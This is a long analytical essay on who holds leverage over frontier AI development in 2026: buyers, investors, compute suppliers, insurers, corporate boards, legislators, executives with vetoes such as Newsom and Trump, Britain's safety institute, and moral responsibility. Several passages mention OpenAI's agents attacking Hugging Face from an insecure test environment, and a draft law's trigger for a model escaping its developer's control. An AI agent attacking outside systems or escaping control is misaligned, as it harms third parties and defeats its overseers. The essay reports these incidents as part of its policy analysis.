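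It would take 150 buyers with a 0.1% share each to reach 15%, or three of Anthropic's five largest customers if each has an average share. The Observer opinion article *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), by an adviser to businesses, urges major banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum requirements for AI suppliers. These would include independent test results, access to evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend use while the supplier fixes a problem. Competition law limits what rival buyers can agree on, as it does for the AI companies.

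Large customers have begun to organise, though mainly to influence the government. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) describes America's AI Deployer Council, which FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched on 19 November. Its adviser John Bailey complains that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using the models. He also worries that abruptly shutting down a dangerous model could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. The council's members may therefore disagree with people who want governments to be able to switch models off.

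A customer who depends on a model can't easily threaten to stop buying it. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, in which 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier cut off service the next day. Zapier sells tools that connect to many suppliers, so it has an interest in that finding. A customer with a second supplier ready is in a stronger position, as the US Defense Department was when it dropped Anthropic.

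### Investors

Investors can refuse to provide money, attach conditions to it, vote their shares or sell them. Most people who bought Anthropic shares in November can do little except sell, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can outvote them. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, invested another $26 billion privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have even less formal power than public shareholders. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that the class of shares Anthropic created for such partners has no vote except where the law requires one.

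An investor could have demanded a safety condition before buying, but Anthropic had plenty of other buyers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. If so, Anthropic could have lost five-sixths of the demand and still sold every share, though probably at a lower price. One research firm expected index funds, which can't credibly threaten not to buy, to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

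Investors have more influence when a company needs a lot of money and few people can provide it. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic by October 2026 and had promised up to $15 billion more if certain conditions were met. An investor of that size could make outside safety tests a condition of the next payment.

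Lenders may soon be in a similar position. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It has raised or held far less, about $239 billion, counting its cash and short-term investments at the end of September plus the money it raised in November. Future revenue will have to cover much of the difference, but Amodei has said he would also like to borrow. Banks routinely attach conditions to large loans, and a few banks can agree on conditions more easily than millions of shareholders can.

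### Suppliers of chips and computing power

A single supplier can change what a frontier AI company is able to sell. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had more demand for its Claude models than it could serve, and Amazon and Google couldn't provide new capacity quickly enough. Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic immediately raised the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026).

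SpaceX can also take the computers back. The agreement is worth $1.25 billion a month and could run until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short commitment in case it needed the capacity itself. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) mentions an alleged clause that lets SpaceX reclaim the computers if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". If the clause exists, it is a safety condition that few customers could obtain. But Musk, who would enforce it, heads a rival AI company and could gain from deciding that Claude had broken it.

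The exit clause could also serve purely commercial purposes. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the agreement and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing power became cheap (凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computers to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026), and ending Anthropic's lease without another tenant would cost it $15 billion a year.

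SpaceX could probably find another tenant, which limits its effect on AI as a whole. If it gave the chips to Google or used them for its own Grok models, Anthropic might train its next model later, but another frontier company would have more computing power. To slow the whole field, a supplier would have to leave chips idle or produce fewer of them, and its competitors would have to be unable to fill the gap. The few companies that make the most advanced chips would be the hardest to replace. Two of them, Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, invested in Anthropic in November, so they currently profit from its growth.

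Google, Amazon and Microsoft have influence over Anthropic because they supply its computing capacity and sell its products. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The three companies also sell Claude to their own customers, which produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these relationships could "adversely affect our access to compute".

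Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from a complete shutdown, but replacing one at short notice is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to buying $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. The head of Amazon's or Google's cloud business therefore has far more power to disrupt Anthropic's plans than any ordinary customer does, although breaking a long contract could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

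### Insurers

An insurer decides which losses to cover, what to charge and what the customer must do first. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest form removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states. Insurers can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use one.

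A customer who dislikes an exclusion can often go to another insurer. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to do that, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But an AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, as is common in the industry. The people who write those forms may therefore influence more policies than the head of any one insurer.

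Insurers' main fear is that one model will fail at thousands of companies at once, a problem that aicentral's *The coverage gap* describes. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. On average, it will pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the businesses all use the same model, and the losses come only when it fails at all of them at once, the average is unchanged, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

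Frontier AI companies already operate with very little insurance against such losses. Munich Re offers a policy for AI model errors that pays up to $50 million, less than 0.04% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Anthropic has told investors that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, and it has kept releasing models. Refusing to insure a frontier company against disaster is therefore unlikely to stop it from releasing models.

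Insurers probably have more influence over businesses that use AI. They began requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for insurance against cyberattacks, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. Some insurers now do something similar with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with independent auditors checking compliance. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, warns that insurers have barely begun to price AI risks. Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

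David Sacks has suggested that insurers could pressure AI executives personally. If staff report a safety problem under the White House accord, he said, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny directors and officers cover for personal liability. That would give executives a reason to fix known problems, but it might also give them a reason to discourage staff from writing problems down.

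### Using AI in one's own company

A retailer's chief executive can decide whether an AI agent may refuse refunds, read employees' messages or choose whom to dismiss, though she can do very little about when the next frontier model arrives. Her board and the law set limits, but no other company will make these decisions if she doesn't. Their effect is also much easier to predict than any effect she might have on frontier development. If she requires a person to review every dismissal that an AI system recommends, all 10,000 of her employees get that protection, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI does.

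The company is also responsible for the results. Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, and the airline had to honour it. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in an open letter that organisations using AI systems capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment.

Observer advises business leaders to keep a record of each agent's actions that the agent can't alter, to have a second person or system approve important actions, and to widen an agent's permissions only for tasks that someone has tested independently. It compares an unchecked agent to Nick Leeson, the trader who brought down Barings bank in 1995 after the bank let him record and settle his own trades. Bloomberg Law says companies should negotiate with suppliers over who pays when AI causes harm. In ITPro, software executive Jan Karstens says teams that had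 planned for the loss of any supplier barely noticed when Anthropic switched off its top models in June.

These precautions make a company's own use of AI safer. They affect frontier development only indirectly, if enough buyers prefer models that are easier to control. They could also speed up that development, since a bank that trusts its safeguards may buy more AI.

### Duties to shareholders

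For most decisions, executives have no legal duty to maximise profit, though some cite one as the reason they can't do more about AI risk. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be loyal to the company and its shareholders and take reasonable care. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore pay more for a safer model or delay deploying an AI agent because it fears lawsuits, angry customers or dependence on one supplier. Delaware courts also expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks, so ignoring AI could be harder to defend than spending money on precautions.

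The law limits how far executives can put other goals ahead of profit. In 2010, a Delaware court rejected a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect the website's public-service culture. The judge held that directors of an ordinary company may not openly disregard its financial value to shareholders. An executive who announced that she would sacrifice profits to slow AI, with no benefit to her company even in the long run, could face a similar challenge. British law tells directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders while also considering employees, customers and the community.

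A public benefit corporation has more freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A fund manager usually has less freedom, because she invests her clients' money and must act in their interests. She can still argue that clients who own shares in hundreds of companies would lose if one AI company caused a disaster that harmed the rest.

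Shareholders' votes usually constrain the head of an ordinary business more than their lawsuits do, because shareholders can replace directors who cost them money even if every decision was legal. But few are likely to do so over a second approval step for an AI agent or a demand for safety tests, which cost a large company little.

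## What governments can change, and how much turns on one officeholder

An AI company that refuses a customer's demand for safety tests risks losing only that customer, but one that refuses a legal requirement can face a fine or a court order, and so can any competitor that does the same. Executives who say they cannot slow down alone are asking for a requirement that also binds their competitors, and only a government can impose one.

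### Powers that companies lack

A law can bind all competitors at once. The House's FRONTIER Act would cover every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress made all of them wait two months before each release, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. This could work whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It would also avoid the legal risk of a private agreement. Plaintiffs have already brought competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

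Governments can also decide who gets advanced chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. In November the department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

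A regulator can demand documents and punish anyone who withholds them, whereas an evaluator invited by a company sees only what the company chooses to show. Legislators can also make the government's own records public. The public knows how many chips the Commerce Department approved because Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

Finally, only national governments can make treaties. Anthropic can promise Google that it will slow down, but it cannot promise China that every American company will, or give Chinese inspectors the right to check whether they have.

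### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the standard argument against the US government slowing AI down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios. Executives make the same argument about rival companies, but it is harder to answer for countries because no higher authority can fine both the United States and China.

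But Bessent's argument counts much more against a long slowdown than against most of the rules Congress is considering. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that both progress at the same speed. If a law makes every American model wait one month for an audit, the lead falls to seven months and stays there, so someone who accepts everything Bessent said about China could still support the audit. But if a law halves the speed of American research, the lead shrinks by six months a year and disappears in sixteen months.

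American policy also affects how fast China can develop AI. Chinese companies would find it harder to catch up without American chips, so an administration that thought a Chinese lead would outweigh everything else had a strong reason not to approve the sale of 880,000 of them. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. By November, Bessent was describing talks in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He had not changed his mind about a pause, but he evidently thought China would agree to some form of cooperation.

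### One person at a veto point

An official with a veto, such as a governor or a president, can block a decision but cannot make it alone. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy is harder to change when more people have to agree and their views are further apart. An American federal law needs a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, it needs two-thirds of both houses.

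How much depends on who holds the office can be put in a short formula. Let *q* be the probability that everyone else approves a bill, *p* the probability that this officeholder would sign it, and *p*′ the probability that whoever would otherwise hold the office would sign. The difference that this person's being in office makes to the bill's chances is

*q* × (*p* − *p*′).

Suppose a strict AI bill has a 10% chance of reaching the president's desk. If the president has a 20% chance of signing it, and the candidate he defeated would have had a 70% chance, then his election lowers the bill's chance of being signed by five percentage points (0.1 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −0.05). Once the bill reaches his desk, the difference is fifty points, so a veto matters most when nearly everyone else has already agreed.

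The formula leaves out how legislators anticipate the president's decision. They may not spend months on a bill they expect the president to veto, so *q* depends on who is president. They may also weaken a bill to get it signed. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the AI safety law that Alex Bores wrote, but only after legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's.

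### Newsom's veto and what he signed afterwards

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

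California's legislators have not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years, so the bill's fate depended on Newsom alone. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported it. Newsom was a likely presidential candidate and governed a state that collects a great deal of tax from the technology industry.

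Another Democratic governor would have faced most of the same pressures, and Newsom does not seem to have been unusual among Democrats. Hochul demanded changes to Bores's law a year later, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut threatened to veto a broad AI bill in 2024. A different governor of California might well have bargained with Wiener over the summer instead of vetoing the bill in the autumn, but probably would not have signed it unchanged.

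A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Wiener had based it on recommendations from experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Crowell & Moring, California also enacted a process for validating AI auditors in autumn 2026. This brought the state closer to the outside checks that Newsom had rejected in 2024.

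The veto therefore mainly delayed the law by about a year and left it weaker. The delay may have mattered, because under SB 1047 outside auditors would have been examining OpenAI's safeguards in the months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can tell whether they would have noticed that the test environment was insecure. Newsom's change of course shows that the same officeholder can decide differently when the bill and the politics are different. Lamont also changed course, signing Connecticut's new AI law in 2026 although the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

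### Trump's refusals and the accord

President Trump spent much of September 2026 dismissing the danger of AI. He accused "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen, though he did not rule out every safeguard (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played a phone call with Trump to a conference audience. In it, Trump said of the fear that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

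On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and he has ordered the government to use it.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its one page at length. Each company promises four things:

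- controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said he favoured self-policing, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. No law enforces the accord, which says only that it "may make sense" to turn its promises into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or set a common method of testing, so the companies will work out the standards among themselves.

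Unlike Amodei's plan to pace the frontier, the accord got Meta to sign. An invitation to the White House is hard to refuse, and a company that has publicly promised audits alongside its rivals is at least easier to embarrass. But none of the six signatories promised to slow down.

Many presidents would have produced something similar. Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, and Congress passed no frontier AI law during his term either. A Republican successor might not be stricter than Trump. Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Kamala Harris, whom Trump beat in 2024, would probably have kept Biden's order that companies report safety tests of their largest models. Trump revoked it on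 his first day back in office. Harris would also have been unlikely to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Trump did in December 2025.

Trump's decisions about Nvidia look the most personal. His administration approved the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang, who had become close to him. In November 2026, Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's board took him back eleven days later after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported writing stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill, which suggests that another Republican president might have chosen differently.

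Trump's tone softened after Democrats won Congress. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave America far behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that he did not say which ones he would accept. No frontier AI bill has reached him yet. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, so in practice Trump will decide whether any strict bill that Congress passes becomes law.

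### Sunak's institute

In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, created a £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models. In November he turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test frontier models for dangers. He announced the institute around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause catastrophic harm.

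Few voters were asking for this. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met Sunak in May, and hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The companies had little reason to object, because the institute could not order them to hand over a model or delay a release. Sunak could also create a small body inside a government department without a vote in Parliament.

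In September 2022, Conservative Party members chose Liz Truss over Sunak as prime minister, and he got the job only because she resigned after seven weeks. Her programme focused on tax cuts and economic growth, so she probably would not have spent a year on AI safety. Keir Starmer, who replaced Sunak in 2024, kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Some government would probably have founded a similar institute soon anyway, because the United States announced its own in the same week as the British summit. Sunak's personal contribution was most likely to get Britain's institute founded earlier and with more funding, and to bring China to the summit.

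An officeholder who starts a modest project nobody else is working on may be harder to replace than one who vetoes a famous bill. Lobbyists and colleagues would have pushed any governor of California towards a similar decision on SB 1047, but hardly anyone was pushing the British government to hire AI researchers.

### Authors, chairs and staff

Most AI laws begin with a little-known legislator. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, the one Newsom vetoed and the later version he signed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within fifteen days. It passed a House committee unanimously. On 12 February 2026, the White House office that deals with states wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House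 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The letter had much the same effect as a veto, although neither the president nor his staff has a vote in Utah. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and what goes into larger bills. In 2025, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn agreed on a shorter ban, but she withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the ban from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Blackburn's withdrawal a few hours earlier probably influenced the result, although the margin was too wide for any single vote to change it.

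The FRONTIER Act shows how an author can change a bill before anyone votes on it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the override.

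Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter rules. The revision also adds audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has not released the full text.

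Whether California, New York and Illinois can go beyond federal law would depend on a few words in one clause of the draft, which Trahan controls for now. Another Democrat in her place would probably have made the same change, because most of the party disliked overriding the states and Democrats needed fewer Republican votes in the House after the election. She had more influence in July, when the House was more closely divided and a different author might have found no Republican partner.

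Congressional staff draft much of the legislation and decide which outside suggestions their bosses see. Companies know this, and Anthropic took its own bill to a few congressional offices.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could act on its own. The draft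 would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the company's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects they would then compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules became outdated. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes the proposal as inconsistent with the company's position in June that states should keep their full authority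 unless there was a strong federal law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that a judge could also halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. He promised to narrow the part that overrides state laws. He argued that courts should act quickly in an emergency, but that a power as large as blocking models needs protection against abuse. TheZvi answers that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also observes that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the damage thresholds.

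Bullock took a milder view, which TheZvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the draft was reasonable and more than other AI companies had offered, but too weak for the politics of October. He also said that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency shutdown powers if they did not trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse those powers.

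Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In 2026 the Trump administration had dropped it as a military supplier and then forced it to switch off two models for nearly three weeks. But those orders relied on existing powers, and a weak safety law would not have prevented the first. A temporary order that expires unless a judge renews it within days would largely address both concerns, because the government could act before a hearing, but no official could keep a model off the market out of spite for long.

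### The case against strong intervention

The risk of abuse is probably the best argument against giving governments more power over AI, because any power to stop a dangerous model can also be used to punish an unpopular company. The fewer people who have to approve the use of such a power, the more depends on who they are. Courts, published reasons and time limits reduce this risk but do not remove it.

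Industry groups talk more about cost. CCIA's chief economist estimates, using the group's own assumptions, that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that some state laws require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He worries that small businesses will leave states where they cannot afford to comply. This is a good argument for consistent rules about everyday products, but a much weaker one for frontier models, because the FRONTIER Act would apply only to the few companies that can afford to train them.

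Legislators may also regulate the wrong thing. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers today's most capable models but, as Newsom objected in 2024, may miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous. If the law is hard to amend, an early mistake could last for years. Fiefia makes a similar argument against the proposed freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Strict rules can also delay useful products, including medical ones, and the people who would have benefited rarely know it.

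### What governments have been urged to do

Proposals for Washington differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what evidence. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators are Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, a power to halt catastrophically risky models and rules on who pays for harm. Without waiting for Congress, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

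Smaller countries have fewer options, but some control things the superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. A Dutch minister's decision on one export licence could therefore affect frontier AI more than most laws the Netherlands might pass about chatbots. Governments in Southeast Asia could inspect the data centres on their territory, where Chinese developers have rented computing power. A country with none of these advantages can still test models, as Britain does, or, as Rob Wiblin suggests, declare an emergency and hope that others follow.

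### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States still had no federal law on frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois had their own laws, and Illinois's included audits. Congress seemed closest to acting on chips, because House leaders from both parties supported adding chip export restrictions to the defence bill before the end of the year. The Senate had also voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation that includes protections against higher electricity bills from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

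The European Union had the strongest binding rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company earning at Anthropic's 2026 rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it, but a company could respond by keeping its newest model out of Europe.

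In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to a U.S.-China dialogue with modest aims (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which match closely except that China's uses "AI" where the U.S. version uses "super intelligence". Both governments promised to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent said the channel and the talks should prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in command (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

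The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The agreement broadened Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, so it did not depend only on Trump's friendship with Xi. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and described Xi's warmth as an attempt to hold off further American chip controls. Neither government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI, or to let the other verify such a limit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

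## How responsibility differs between roles

Dario Amodei can delay a frontier model by six weeks. A citizen who writes to her senator may win an AI bill a few more minutes of an aide's attention. Most people would conclude that he bears far more responsibility than she does for how AI turns out. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The more power a person has to prevent a serious harm, the more that person owes to preventing it.
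2. People who create a risk and profit from it owe more than people who do neither.
3. The head of a frontier AI company has more power over AI's dangers than a private citizen, does more to create them, and profits more from them.

Few people would dispute the third premise. The other two need separate defences, because the people with power over AI aren't always the people who create the risk. The Dutch minister who decides whether ASML may export a chipmaking machine has a lot of power over AI but has never built a model. A pensioner whose index fund holds Anthropic shares profits a little from AI and has almost no power over it.

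The meaning of "far more" is also unclear. Suppose an hour of an executive's time reduces the risk a million times as much as an hour of a citizen's. If the citizen owes one hour a year, the executive can't owe a million hours, which is about 114 years. But he can owe larger sacrifices, such as giving up a profitable release. He can also owe particular acts, such as running a safety test. A citizen with a free evening may reasonably spend it on malaria instead of AI, but the executive can't justify skipping the test by donating to a malaria charity.

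### Blame and forward-looking responsibility

When people ask who is responsible for an AI disaster, they may want to know who is to blame for it or who has a duty to prevent the next one. *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* (Torpman, 2024) gives the usual conditions for each. A person deserves blame for a bad outcome only if she contributed to it, acted voluntarily, and could have foreseen and avoided it. She can have a forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to prevent the next disaster, without having done anything wrong, but only if she is able to carry it out.

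An ordinary voter was not to blame when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because she had no part in the test and no warning of it. She may still have a duty to support laws that would make another attack less likely. Whether OpenAI's managers deserve blame depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the test environment, but they had a duty to fix that environment either way.

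The heads of AI companies would find it hard to plead ignorance. Amodei has written long essays about the dangers, so if an Anthropic model caused a disaster of the kind he describes, he couldn't say he hadn't foreseen it. An executive who had avoided the subject wouldn't have a much better excuse. Torpman argues that people who keep themselves ignorant to escape blame deserve blame for their ignorance.

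Forward-looking responsibility usually leaves a person some choice about how to meet it. Torpman draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who describes this responsibility as seeing to it that something happens. A chief executive doesn't have to run the safety tests himself, but he must make sure somebody does and check now and then that the tests still work. If his staff tested a model as well as anyone could and the model still caused harm, he might have met his responsibility in full.

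### When many people share the work

Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The same is true of a company with thousands of employees.

Thompson rejects two common solutions. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything. This can be unfair to a leader whose staff hid a problem, or too easy on leaders, who sometimes lose nothing by accepting responsibility in public. President Kennedy's approval rating rose after he did so for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The other solution is to hold the whole organisation responsible, which treats the person who argued against a decision the same as the person who pushed it through.

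Thompson prefers to ask two questions about each person: whether her acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether she acted knowingly and freely. The excuse "someone else would have done it" responds to the first question, while "nobody told me" and "I was following orders" respond to the second.

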